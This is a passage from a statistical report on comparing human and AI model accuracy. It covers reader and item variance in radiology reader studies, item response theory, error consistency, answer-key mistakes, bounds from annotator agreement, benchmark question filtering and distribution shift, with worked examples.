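The reader effect is how far the model's lead over this reader differs from its lead over the average reader. The item effect is how far this item favours the model or the readers in general. The residual is whatever is peculiar to this reader on this item, such as a lapse of attention. With J readers who all answer the same K items, the variance of the measured gap is

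σ²(reader) / J + σ²(item) / K + σ²(residual) / (J × K)

More items shrink the second and third terms but not the first. If the reader effects have a standard deviation of 5 points, three readers leave a standard error of at least 5 / √3, or about 2.9 points, however many items they answer.

The table below gives the standard error for several designs, calculated assuming an item variance of 0.04 and a residual variance of 0.06. Their sum is close to the variance of the differences in the running example.

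| Readers | Items | Human answers needed | From readers, points | From items and residual, points | Total, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 2.9 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| 15 | 200 | 3,000 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 30,000 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

With only three readers, using ten times as many items hardly helps. Spreading the original 3,000 answers over 15 readers cuts the total by a third, although recruiting 15 radiologists is harder than recruiting three.

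The interval is wider than these standard errors suggest, because three readers also give a poor estimate of the spread between readers. The multiplier is about 4 instead of 1.96, so the model's 3-point lead over the average reader has an interval of roughly −9 to +15 points. A clinic that employs exactly these three people can leave out the reader term, which narrows the interval to +1.5 to +4.5 points. It can conclude that the model is more accurate than its staff on average.

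The Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz method (1992) is one of two standard versions of this analysis in radiology. It leaves out each case in turn and recalculates each reader's score. Each case then gets a "pseudo-value", which is K times the full score minus K − 1 times the score without that case, where K is the number of cases. The method splits the variance of these pseudo-values into parts. For plain accuracy, the pseudo-value is just the correctness label, so the method is more useful for measures such as AUC, which are not averages over single cases. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* used it to compare cardiologists' AUC with and without an AI's help.

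The Obuchowski-Rockette method (1995) starts from each reader's overall score. Readers who saw the same cases tend to do well or badly together, so the method estimates the correlation between their errors. Hillis, Smith and Chen (2022), in *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters*, set out the model in full and explain that its conclusions apply to both the reader and case populations.

Both methods were designed to compare two imaging techniques that the same readers use, but an AI working alone has no readers. Chakraborty's *Standalone CAD*, a chapter of an online statistics book, solves this by subtracting the AI's score from each radiologist's score on the same cases and analysing the differences. Its example compares nine radiologists with an older program for finding cancers on mammograms. The score is the share of cancers located correctly when the radiologist or program raises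 false alarms on 20% of healthy cases. The program scored 59.2%, while the radiologists averaged 71.0% and ranged from 65.0% to 80.6%.

Treating the mammograms as fixed gives the radiologists' 11.9-point lead a confidence interval of 7.8 to 15.9 points and a p-value of 0.00015. Treating both the radiologists and the mammograms as samples widens the interval to 0.4 to 23.3 points and raises p to 0.042. On AUC, the same change raises p from 0.012 to 0.32. Chakraborty's figures imply that the mammograms contributed 5.5 points of standard error and the radiologists only 1.8, so this study needed more mammograms, unlike the intussusception study, which needed more readers.

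Health Imaging's *AI proves a qualified second reader for screening mammography* describes an extreme example, a British study where an AI tied with the average of 552 readers on 120 mammogram cases. If the readers' scores had a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error of their average would be only 0.2 points, so nearly all the uncertainty would come from the cases.

### Skills that depend on the kind of question

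A reader's accuracy can vary with the kind of question, although this report has so far treated it as a single number. A radiologist who is excellent at fractures may be ordinary at lung nodules, and a model may have different strengths from the radiologist. An item type is a subpopulation of items, such as fractures or nodules, within which investigators measure the gap between human and model accuracy separately.

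Item response theory, which psychologists developed for designing exams, gives each answerer a skill s and each item a difficulty d. The probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − d))

An answerer whose skill equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The chance rises to 73% if the skill is one unit higher, and to 95% if it is three units higher. If answerers differ in only one skill, the one with more of it is more likely to be right on every item. The gap between two answerers can then grow or shrink from one set of items to another, but it can't reverse.

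The result can reverse if each answerer has a separate skill for each item type. In the table below, a reader has a skill of 3 on type A and 2 on type B, and the model has a skill of 2.5 on both.

| Item difficulty | Reader, type A | Reader, type B | Model, either type | Gap on A, points | Gap on B, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (easy) | 99.3% | 98.2% | 98.9% | −0.4 | +0.7 |
| 0 | 95.3% | 88.1% | 92.4% | −2.8 | +4.3 |
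| 2 (hard) | 73.1% | 50.0% | 62.2% | −10.9 | +12.2 |

The reader is ahead on type A and the model on type B at every level of difficulty, but the size of the gap depends heavily on difficulty, even though nobody's skill changes. A test of easy items will therefore show almost no difference between two answerers who would be far apart on hard ones.

Questions can be grouped by a model's confidence as well as by subject. Liu, Wei and colleagues, in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, grouped small photographs by how confident an image classifier was in its answer. Overall, all 13 classifiers (84.5% to 90.0% accurate) were more accurate than the three sets of human labels (81.9% to 82.8%). But people were more accurate on photographs where the classifiers had low confidence. The classifiers' confidence strongly predicted whether they were right but barely predicted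 whether a person was.

Grouping items by the model's confidence is useful because that confidence is available before anyone marks the answer. Liu and colleagues also grouped the photographs by how many of the other classifiers got them right, but that result is harder to interpret. Classifiers make many of the same errors, so choosing photographs that most of them missed biases the comparison in favour of the people.

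The formula also assumes that an item is equally difficult for everyone. If two groups with the same skill have different chances of getting an item right, the item shows differential item functioning. Investigators look for this by matching people and models on their scores on the rest of the test, then comparing them on the item. Suppose that among those who score 80% on the other items, people get this one right 85% of the time and models 40%. Something about the item is then harder for the models or easier for the people. The cause could be a real difference in ability or an accident of presentation, such as an image format that the models handle badly, and investigators have to examine the item to find out which.

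Even translating a question can change its difficulty. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) analysed language models' answers to the same questions in English and other languages. On average, 48.3% of the items in a set of mathematics problems differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions, as did 31.8% in a broader set of exam questions. Across all items in both sets, the average shift was large enough to change a 50% chance of a right answer by about 22 percentage points. This is a reason not to assume that a difficulty estimated from people's answers holds for a model.

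*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews attempts to estimate the difficulty of exam questions from language models' answers. The models often rank questions from easy to hard in much the same order as people do, but how closely the orders match varies widely between subjects and tests. On a Brazilian school exam with 1,031 questions, ten models' answers consistently made the questions look easier than they were for students.

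### Small types and many types

Splitting a test by question type leaves few items in each type. Suppose one type has 25 of the 1,000 items in the running example. Only the model is right on three of them, and the human and the model score the same on each of the other 22. The gap is +12 points, compared with −2 overall, but its standard error is about 6.5 points. Three items are too few to take the +12 at face value, but ignoring it would assume that the gap is the same for every type.

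Partial pooling is a compromise. It estimates the gap for a type as

w × (the type's own gap) + (1 − w) × (the overall gap), where w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

τ is the standard deviation of the true gaps between types, and SE is the standard error of the type's own gap. If τ is 3 points, w is about 0.18 and the estimate is +0.5 points. If the same +12 gap came from 400 items, w would be 0.77 and the estimate about +9 points. The same method works for readers' skills. It pulls the estimate for someone who read ten fracture scans towards the average reader's skill on fractures.

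The result depends on τ, which is uncertain with only a few types. Partial pooling also assumes that a small type is probably much like the others. Usually it is, but pooling would make a rare cancer that the model never detects look less alarming, so it is sensible to report the raw counts next to the pooled estimate.

Searching through many question types carries the same risk as testing many models. If the 1,000 items were split into 20 types of 50, and the true gap were −2 points in every type, each measured gap would have a standard error of about 4.5 points. The largest of the 20 measured gaps would then be about +6 on average, and an investigator would almost always find at least one type where the model scored higher.

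The best protection against chance findings is to name the question types before seeing the results, or to test a surprising result on new questions. The model's lead may be significant on fractures but not on nodules simply because there were fewer nodules. To show that the two gaps differ, researchers need to test the difference between them.

### People and AI systems on quiz questions

Gor, Daumé and colleagues (2024) carried out an early large comparison of people and AI systems on quiz questions. In *Do great minds think alike?*, they developed an item response model called CAIMIRA and fitted it to over 300,000 answers from 155 quiz players and about 70 AI systems. CAIMIRA gives each answerer five skills and each question five weights that add up to 1, rather than assigning each question to a single type. It then uses those weights to average the differences between skill and difficulty.

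Suppose there are two skills, a person has values of 2 and 0 on them, a model has values of 1 and 2, and all the difficulties are 0. On a question with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the person's weighted average is 1.6 and the model's is 1.2, so the person has an 83% chance of being right and the model has a 77% chance. If the weights are swapped, the person's chance falls to 60% and the model's rises to 86%. CAIMIRA calculates the weights and difficulties from the question's text, so it can make predictions for questions that nobody has answered yet.

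The researchers named each of the five skills by looking at the questions that gave it the most weight. People were strongest on what the study calls abductive recall, where the clues are indirect, such as a description of a novel's plot that leaves out the characters' names. Large language models such as GPT-4 Turbo often beat people on questions about historical events, where the clues were more specific. People and models both did well on science questions.

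These models are long out of date, so the study is now mainly of interest for its method and how it defined the human side. Most players had answered only a few dozen questions, so Gor and colleagues built 20 "human agents". Five were single players, and the other 15 were groups of five, ten or 15 players with similar skill. A group's answer to a question was the majority answer among the members who had answered it, or one person's answer if only that person had. A group's score therefore mixes individual accuracy with the accuracy of majority votes.

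The conclusion depended on which people were compared with the model. The study reports that people surpassed GPT-4 Turbo on indirect clues, but that GPT-4 Turbo matched individual players on complex questions of this kind. Each question revealed its clues one at a time, and some of the data were inferred, because a player who answered correctly after two clues was counted as correct for every later clue. The questions had also been public since 2011, so some of them may have been in the models' training data.

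More recent work on images also finds that model rankings depend on the task. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 vision models on four tasks, including recognising objects from their silhouettes and picking the odd one out of three colours. A model's rank on one task was a poor predictor of its rank on another, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.62.

### Failing on the same items

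Sorting items into types is useful only if someone has thought of the right types. Error consistency, described in the first section, doesn't require types. It measures how much more often two answerers fail on the same items than chance would predict.

Whether a person and a model fail on the same items affects how much the gap in their accuracy will change in a new setting. If the same scans are hard for both, a harder set will probably lower both accuracies. If their errors are unrelated, the scans that one gets wrong may not be hard for the other, and a different selection could widen or narrow the gap.

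Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) give a simple interpretation of error consistency in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. If the model and the human are equally accurate, and the model copies the human's result, right or wrong, on some share of items and answers independently on the rest, then error consistency equals the share copied. In the running example, the accuracies are close and error consistency is 0.32, so it is as if the model copied the human on about a third of the items.

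Measuring error consistency requires many items. In the running example, the 95% interval is roughly 0.22 to 0.42, but with 160 items it would widen to about 0.07 to 0.57. Early studies often used few items and gave no intervals for individual models. Klein and colleagues reanalysed two well-known benchmarks with a bootstrap over the items. They still found the general difference between people and models, but many of the differences between models were not significant.

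In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues measured an average error consistency of 0.32 between pairs of people on 160 line drawings, and 0.55 between pairs of image classifiers. Errors were much more similar among classifiers than among people, but the classifiers' errors had little in common with the people's. For an item response model, 70 AI systems that share most of their errors provide much less information than 70 independent examinees.

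The same ten people had also identified silhouettes, with an average accuracy of 75%, while the classifiers of the time averaged 54%. Athreya and Malladi used the silhouette data again in 2026, and 34 of their 45 models were more accurate than the people. Only four of those 34 were as consistent with the people as the people were with each other. Athreya and Malladi conclude that a model's accuracy is weak evidence of whether it errs where people do.

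That is probably right, but their comparison makes accurate models look less human than they are. Klein and colleagues show that two answerers with very different accuracies can't have a high error consistency. Suppose people score 75% and a model scores 95%. Even if the model fails only on items that the people also miss, the two are both right or both wrong on 80% of items, compared with 72.5% expected by chance, and error consistency is just 0.27. For a model that scores 85%, the maximum is 0.69. This limit doesn't affect pairs of people, because their accuracies are similar. Some of the 30 models may therefore have fallen short partly because they made fewer mistakes. The test also used only 80 silhouettes, too few to rank the models reliably.

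## How the answer key and the choice of questions tilt the result

People and models can make the same mistakes, and either can share mistakes with the answer key. Premise 3 allows for some mistakes in the key, as long as they lower both scores equally. It also allows for hard or easy questions, as long as nobody chose them based on what one side tends to get right.

### Unrelated mistakes and shared mistakes

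Suppose a task has two possible answers, such as "fracture" and "no fracture". The human is truly right on 90% of items and the model on 92%, so the model's true lead is 2 points. The answer key is wrong on 5% of items.

Suppose first that the key's mistakes are unrelated to the human's or the model's. The human matches the key when both are right (0.90 × 0.95) or both are wrong (0.10 × 0.05), for a total of 86.0%. The same calculation gives 87.8% for the model, so the gap shrinks to 1.8 points. In general, a key with a share e of unrelated mistakes multiplies the gap by 1 − 2e. Such a key can hide a small gap but won't reverse it unless more than half of its answers are wrong.

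Now suppose the human makes all of the key's mistakes. The human is still wrong on 10% of items, but these include the 5% where the key is wrong, and those answers count as correct. The human scores 95% and the model still scores 87.8%, so the human now leads instead of the model, although neither one's skill has changed.

| Mistakes in the key | Human's score | Model's score | Measured gap, points |
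|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 92.0% | +2.0 |
| Unrelated to either side's | 86.0% | 87.8% | +1.8 |
| Human makes them all | 95.0% | 87.8% | −7.2 |
| Model makes them all | 86.0% | 97.0% | +11.0 |

The scores can hide the model's lead even if the human makes only some of the same mistakes as the answer key. The human would make 10% of the key's mistakes by chance, and the two scores tie when that share reaches 28%.

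In a two-answer task, a mistake in the key doesn't change which items are discordant (one side right, the other wrong), but it credits the wrong side on a discordant item. Mistakes unrelated to either side's answers shrink the accuracy gap by a tenth and leave the number of discordant items the same, so detecting the gap takes about 23% more items.

Human readers are likely to share the answer key's mistakes if a panel of similar readers set the key from the same images, and models are likely to share them if they learned from labels from the same source. *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) describes an experiment that put the same errors into the labels used to train models and the labels used to check them. The models still appeared to perform well with up to 25% of the labels wrong. A key based on a different kind of evidence is safer, as in the intussusception study, where the key came from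 ultrasound and the radiologists and the AI saw only X-rays.

If the error rates are known, a formula can correct for them. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, use it for AI systems that mark other models' answers. If the marking accepts a share s of right answers and a share α of wrong ones, an answerer with true accuracy θ gets a measured accuracy of

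q = sθ + α(1 − θ), so θ = (q − α) / (s − α)

If the key's mistakes are unrelated to those of the human and the model, s is 0.95 and α is 0.05 for both, and the formula recovers their true accuracies of 90% for the human and 92% for the model. But if the human makes all of the key's mistakes, the key accepts all of the human's right answers and half of the wrong ones, so s is 1 and α is 0.5. Using 0.95 and 0.05 anyway would give an estimate of 100% for the human's accuracy. Investigators therefore need to estimate the two rates separately for the people and the model, which requires some items with trustworthy answers.

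Some researchers save work by rechecking only the items where the model disagrees with the key. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) did this for two OpenAI models and found that the annotators, not the models, were wrong on many of these items. Counting the models' answers to those items as correct would raise GPT-4o's accuracy to 91%. The study calls that conclusion premature, because the annotators may also have been wrong on items where the models agreed with them.

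In the example with unrelated mistakes, such a recheck would fix the key everywhere except on the 0.4% of items where the model is wrong too. The model would then score 92.4% and the human 89.7%, so the gap would be 2.7 points instead of 2. If the model made all of the key's mistakes, the recheck would change nothing and the gap would stay at 11 points. A better method is to recheck a random sample of all items without telling the checkers who gave which answer.

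Corrections to a key can matter a great deal. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected the labels of POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about which objects are in an image, and some of the best-ranked models fell to the bottom. (Researchers have also relabelled ImageNet, as a later section describes.)

### One set of answers, two keys

*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) marked the same answers against two keys. The answers came from 51 Hungarian high-school students and an image classifier, who looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays. The first key was the labels in the public repository that supplied the images. The second came from a radiologist and two trainee radiologists, who gave 23 of the images a borderline grade that fits neither answer. The main analysis left those images out.

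The model scored 70.0% and the unaided students 60.4% against the repository's labels. On the 27 images that remained when the panel's grades were used as the key, the model scored 77.8% and the students 78.4%. The study's counts show that this reversal came mostly from the change of images rather than from the better key. The table uses the answers that students gave before seeing the model's output in a separate session, because the published counts allow those answers to be broken down.

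| Images and key | Students | Model | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50, repository labels | 60.4% | 70.0% | +9.6 |
| 27 clear images, repository labels | 74.7% | 74.1% | −0.6 |
| 27 clear images, panel's grades | 79.3% | 77.8% | −1.5 |
| 23 borderline images, repository labels | 43.6% | 65.2% | +21.6 |

Dropping the borderline images changed the accuracy gap by about 10 points, while changing the labels on the rest changed it by only about one. The model's whole lead came from images on which the panel would not give a definite answer. The model was trained on labels from the same repository, so it may have learned that repository's conventions for borderline knees. Baltay and colleagues checked whether the model tended to agree with the repository's labels where the panel disputed them. They found no sign of this, but 50 images are too few to settle the question.

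The panel's key isn't clearly better, either. Before its three members discussed the images, their grades on the five-grade scale agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. The researchers also chose the 50 images so that the model would get exactly 35 right by the repository's labels. The gaps therefore can't be used to estimate how the model would compare with students on ordinary knee X-rays.

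### Comparing people and models without true answers

For some tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, the annotators' votes are the only answer key. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2023) shows that, under two assumptions, a model can still be proved more accurate than the average annotator. The method calculates an upper bound on the average annotator's accuracy and a lower bound on the model's, and the model is more accurate if its lower bound is above the annotator's upper bound.

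The upper bound comes from how often annotators agree. Any two annotators, i and j, agree whenever both are right, and sometimes when both are wrong:

P(i and j agree) ≥ P(both right)

The first assumption is that when one annotator is right, another is at least as likely to be right as usual. This is plausible because some items are easy for everyone. It follows that

P(both right) ≥ P(i right) × P(j right)

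Averaging over all pairs, including each annotator paired with themselves, turns the right-hand side into the square of the average accuracy. So the average accuracy is at most the square root of the average agreement.

Suppose there are three annotators, and each pair agrees on 85% of items. Three of the nine ordered pairs match an annotator with themselves, so their agreement is 100%. The average agreement is (3 × 1 + 6 × 0.85) / 9 = 0.90, and its square root gives a strict bound of 94.9%. Leaving out the self-pairs gives an approximate bound of √0.85, or 92.2%. This approximation can be slightly too low if some annotators are better than others, but for accuracies of 85%, 90% and 95% the error is at most about 0.05 points.

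The lower bound comes from how often the model matches the annotators' combined label, such as their majority vote. The second assumption is that where this label is wrong, the model gives the true answer at least as often as it repeats the mistake. Then

P(model matches label) = P(both right) + P(both make the same mistake)
≤ P(both right) + P(model right, label wrong) = P(model right)

The model's ordinary score against the majority vote is therefore a lower bound on its true accuracy. In the example, a model that matches the majority on 93% of items exceeds the approximate bound but not the strict one, and one that matches on 96% exceeds both. A model that matches on 90% may still be better than the annotators, because its true accuracy could be well above its score.

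These bounds assume that the agreement rates are known exactly. To allow for sampling error, Xu and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution but gives conservative estimates. A model with a 96% match needs about 3,000 items to pass the approximate bound with 95% confidence. With 1,000 items, the confidence is only about 45%.

The researchers applied the method to published results on two well-known language tasks. In SNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Agreement among five annotators gave a strict bound of 90.4%, and SemBERT, a model from 2020, matched the majority on 91.9% of 10,000 items. Using the approximate bound, the researchers were more than 99.9% confident that SemBERT beat the average annotator. They were only 62% confident for the best model at classifying film reviews as positive or negative,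 partly because that test had 1,821 items.

### When the model copies the annotators

The first assumption fails if annotators have complementary strengths, but this rarely causes trouble. Even if two annotators are each 90% accurate and never err on the same item, they agree on 80% of items, which gives an approximate bound of 89.4%, only 0.6 points below their true accuracy.

The second assumption is much more likely to fail. Suppose the three annotators from the earlier example, who agree pairwise on 85% of items in a task with two possible answers, are all right on 77.5% of items. Two are right on another 17.5%, and only one is right on the remaining 5%. Their average accuracy is 90.8%, and the majority vote is wrong on 5% of items. A model that is right on 90% of items and repeats every one of the majority's mistakes will match the majority on 95% of items, which is above even the strict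 bound of 94.9%. By this method, the model would count as better than the average annotator, although it is slightly worse.

Xu and colleagues tested both assumptions on two tasks with known answers. Ten annotators looked at computer-generated images of 20 to 40 objects and named the most common colour or shape. Annotators were right about the colour 83.6% of the time overall and 85.0% of the time when another annotator was right, as the first assumption requires. The second assumption also held. When most annotators got the shape wrong, the weaker of two models was right 57.9% of the time and the stronger one 89.5%.

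But these models had trained on separate generated images and never saw the annotators' answers, so they could not have copied the annotators' mistakes. Most language models for tasks like SNLI learned from human labels, often from the same pool of annotators. The test therefore provides little evidence about the second assumption in the cases where people would want to use the method.

Xu and colleagues suggest collecting some true answers and checking, but a precise check can require many of them. If the majority is wrong on 5% of items, 400 true answers would reveal only about 20 of its mistakes. If the model repeated half of those, the 95% interval for the share of mistakes it repeats would be roughly 28% to 72%. Choosing items on which the annotators disagreed would supply more mistakes, but the model may be less likely to copy these than mistakes that every annotator made.

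Even a sound certificate shows only that a model is more accurate than the average annotator. The method cannot show that a model beats the majority vote, which is right on 95% of items in this example.

### Items on which experts disagree

Experts also agree more on some items than on others. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) sort items by how many experts gave the majority answer and measure accuracy within each group.

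The argument starts from a simple probability model. If three of five doctors call a scan abnormal, the answer key lists it as abnormal, but another doctor with similar training has only about a 60% chance of giving that answer. Someone who flips a coin has a 50% chance. If all five doctors agree, another doctor will nearly always match them, while the coin flipper still has a 50% chance. On a test full of contested scans, a good doctor and a coin flipper will therefore get similar scores.

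The researchers checked this on 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists voted on the answer key, and three other radiologists and several AI models answered the same questions. The table shows the accuracy gap for one model, Gemini 3.0 Preview. The brackets give the model's accuracy, then the radiologists' average.

| Finding | 3 of 5 agree | 4 of 5 agree | All 5 agree | All X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
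| Support devices, such as tubes | −5 (62, 67) | −13 (77, 90) | −26 (72, 98) | −21 (72, 93) |
| Lung opacity | −3 (59, 62) | −1 (82, 83) | −7 (89, 96) | −5 (81, 86) |
| Enlarged heart | −3 (63, 66) | −7 (72, 79) | −7 (91, 98) | −6 (75, 81) |

The radiologists' accuracy on contested X-rays was close to the predicted 60%, and the model usually trailed them most on X-rays where the experts all agreed. For support devices, the model would have trailed by 5 points on a test of only contested X-rays and by 26 points on a test of only unanimous ones.

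Elangovan and colleagues conclude that overall scores can make weak models look like experts, but their most striking example is weaker evidence than it seems. On enlarged hearts, Gemini was only 2 points behind overall on F1, a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct, but 35 points behind on the 162 X-rays where the experts all agreed. Only about six of those 162 showed an enlarged heart, so a few errors can change F1 a lot. On accuracy, Gemini was 6 points behind overall and 7 points behind where the experts agreed.

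Unanimous items also favour a radiologist over a model, because they are the items that radiologists find easy or all get wrong in the same way. A subtle tumour that most radiologists miss would count as contested or, worse, as a unanimous "normal". Breaking the accuracy gap down by agreement helps show how much of it depends on doubtful answers, but the gap on unanimous items is not the true gap.

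The same paper's analysis of about 200,000 mammograms had no separate reader to compare with the AI, so the researchers simulated one by picking at random from the verdicts that had set the answer key. Where the two original doctors agreed, the simulated reader was therefore guaranteed to score 100%. The AI's 42-point deficit on those cases measures only how often it disagreed with the doctors.

An annotator whose vote helped set the key gets a smaller advantage of this kind. In the three-annotator example, annotators match the majority on 92.5% of items on average but are right on only 90.8%. Investigators can avoid this by leaving an annotator's vote out of the key when scoring that annotator.

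### Choosing questions by who got them right

Even with a perfect answer key, the choice of questions can produce almost any gap between human and model accuracy. The table below shows the results of filtering the questions in different ways in the running example, where the human scored 93% and the model 91% on 1,000 questions.

| Items kept | Number | Human | Model | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
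| All | 1,000 | 93.0% | 91.0% | −2.0 |
| Those the human got right | 930 | 100% | 93.5% | −6.5 |
| Those the human got wrong | 70 | 0% | 57.1% | +57.1 |
| Those the model got wrong | 90 | 66.7% | 0% | −66.7 |
| Those at least one got wrong | 130 | 46.2% | 30.8% | −15.4 |

The last filter treats both sides alike. It drops the items that both got right, which keeps the sign of the gap but makes it look nearly eight times as large. The others favour one side heavily, and test designers have ordinary reasons to use them. They drop questions that people fail because such questions may be unclear, and they look for questions that models fail because a test that every model passes is useless for comparing them. (Radiology studies with hand-picked hard cases raise a similar problem, which the section on hospitals covers.)

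Keeping only the questions that models fail also selects for questions where the answer key is wrong. In the two-answer example with a key that is wrong on 5% of items, the 92%-accurate model disagrees with the key on 12.2% of items, and the key is wrong on 38% of those. If the filter keeps only items where two such models both disagree with the key, and their errors are unrelated, the key is wrong on 87% of the items it keeps.

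Real filters have this effect too. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) checked image sets built from photographs that models had failed on. It estimates that 39% of the labels in part of one such set, ImageNet-Hard, are wrong (interval 30% to 49%). Most of the images that pass the strictest filters either have wrong labels or show several objects, in which case more than one answer could be right.

### Humanity's First Exam

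*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of filter. This Google benchmark tests whether AI models can reliably answer questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. At least one of five models had to fail a candidate question at least once in four tries. Four people then answered each of the 315 candidates, without calculators or web searches, and the researchers kept only questions that at least three of them got right. A quality check removed more, leaving 136.

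People's accuracy was 80.3% on all 315 candidate questions and 90.8% on the 136 that were retained. Part of this 10.5-point rise is luck, because both figures come from the same responses and nobody answered the retained questions again after the filtering.

Suppose all 315 questions were equally hard, and everyone had an 80.3% chance of getting each one right. On about 82% of the questions, at least three of the four people would still happen to be right, and the group's accuracy on those questions would be 87.6%. Four new people would average 80.3% on the same questions. This is regression to the mean, which means that results selected for being unusually good tend to be closer to average the next time.

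The real questions did vary in difficulty, so the filter also kept easier ones. All four people solved 50.5% of the candidates, and exactly three solved another 29.2%. A simple model in which each question has its own chance of a right answer, drawn from a beta distribution, fits these figures well. Under this model, new people would score about 85% on the retained questions, so just under half of the rise would come from easier questions and the rest from luck. The later quality check seems to have made little difference to the human score, because accuracy was already 90.8% on the 251 questions that passed the human filter.

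The 18 models in the main results averaged about 90% on the 136 retained questions, so they appear to tie with the people, who scored 90.8%. But if new people scored 85%, the models would be about 5 points ahead. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on the full benchmark, which adds three variants of each question, so it would be ahead of either human figure.

Kelly and colleagues compare people with models using the people's answers to all 315 candidate questions. They warn that only the ranking of categories is comparable, and they do not claim a tie. People were most accurate on picture questions, at 84%, and least accurate on mathematical and algorithmic ones, at 76%. The models showed the opposite order, scoring 83% on picture questions and 98% on mathematical and algorithmic ones. Adding picture questions would therefore improve people's results relative to the models', while adding arithmetic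 would do the reverse. Filtering can also change the mix of questions. Three of the original 23 categories, including calculations with dates and times, had no questions left by the end.

### New readers and new models

Selecting questions that a model failed lowers its score in the same way. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering any question correctly, and a test designer runs it four times on each question and keeps those with at least one error. The model scores 73% on the kept questions in those four runs, but it would score 95% on them in new runs.

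Researchers can reduce the effect of luck by measuring accuracy with answers that played no part in the filtering. Kelly and colleagues did this only partly for the models. A question became a candidate only if certain models failed it, and none of those models was among the 18 in the main results. Sixteen of the 18 came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions. But the researchers used answers from models in the main results in a later quality check, which removed 115 of the 251 questions that had passed the human filter. For the human results, they could have recruited new people to answer the 136 retained questions, or filtered on the answers of two of their four people and measured accuracy on the answers of the other two.

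Testing new models doesn't remove the whole effect, because they may share the old models' weaknesses. In one group of four closely related spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question. If the old models had failed for similar reasons, the filter would have selected questions hard for the new ones too. New readers would remove the luck from the human score, but the retained questions would still be easier for people than the ones the researchers discarded.

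The quality check probably favoured the models slightly. It used their answers, so it was more likely to catch an error in the key that marked them wrong than an error the models also made. Testing new people and new models on a random sample of the discarded questions would show how much the selection changed the gap between human and model accuracy.

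## How a change of setting shrinks, widens or reverses the gap

A comparison can pass every check so far and still be wrong about another setting. Premise 4 is that the new setting resembles the old one in everything that affects the gap between human and model accuracy. A distribution shift is any difference between the items or conditions of the test and those of the target population. A shift changes the gap only if it affects human and model accuracy by different amounts, and many shifts don't.

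Four kinds of change in setting can shrink, widen or reverse the gap between human and model accuracy. The last column of the table gives the names that *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) uses for shifts in medical images.

| What changes | Example | Name in medical imaging |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of item types | Older patients, so more hip fractures | Population shift |
| Prevalence | A screening programme instead of a cancer clinic | Prevalence shift |
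| Accuracy within a type | A new scanner, or a disease that looks different in these patients | Acquisition shift, manifestation shift |
| Working conditions | Less time per scan, or no access to earlier scans | None |

The same paper lists a fifth shift, annotation shift, a change in how people apply the labels. It changes the answer key but leaves the answers being scored the same. Papers on machine learning often use a broader term, covariate shift. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) defines it as a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between an input and its correct answer intact, and names scanners, protocols and patient populations as common causes. That definition covers both a new mix of familiar images and images unlike any in the test. Anyone who knows the accuracy gap for each type of image can calculate the effect of a new mix, but the effect of a new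 kind of image has to be measured.

### The mix of item types

The overall gap is a weighted average of the gaps by item type, and each type's weight is its share of the items. Take a model that leads radiologists by 10 points on type A, say fractures, and trails them by 6 points on type B, say lung nodules. If fractures make up a share w of the items, the overall gap is

10w − 6(1 − w) = 16w − 6

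The model leads the radiologists by 3.6 points in a hospital where 60% of the items are fractures, but trails them by 2.8 points in one where 20% are. They tie at 37.5%. This change in the sign of the gap between two settings is a reversal, and it happens even though neither the radiologists nor the model got better or worse at anything.

A change in the mix of question types can reverse the gap by itself only if each side leads on at least one type. If the model led by 10 points on fractures and by 2 on nodules, no mix of the two could bring its lead below 2 points. Comparing accuracy by type is therefore a useful check, but it can miss differences within a type. Radiologists might still lead on very small nodules, and the model could then trail them at a hospital that sees mostly those.

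A model's overall score can be a poor guide to its accuracy on a rare type of input. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on each of several image sets in which one subpopulation heavily outnumbered another, typically by 90% to 10%. They then tested the models on an even mix. A model that is right on 95% of the majority images and 50% of the minority images would score 90.5% on a 90/10 mix and 72.5% on an even one. A person who is right on 88% of both types would trail that model by 2.5 points on the 90/10 mix and lead it by 15.5 points on the even mix.

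Some of the image sets contained misleading clues, such as cats appearing mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. Liang and colleagues found that in certain ranges, models that did better on the majority images did consistently worse on the minority images. A buyer who picks the model with the best overall score could be picking the one whose lead depends most on the mix of the two.

### How much of a change comes from the mix

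Several things usually change at once. Suppose that fractures fall from 60% to 20% of the items and the model's lead on fractures falls from 10 points to 4, while it still trails by 6 points on the other items. The new overall gap is 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 6 = −4.0 points, down 7.6 points from 3.6.

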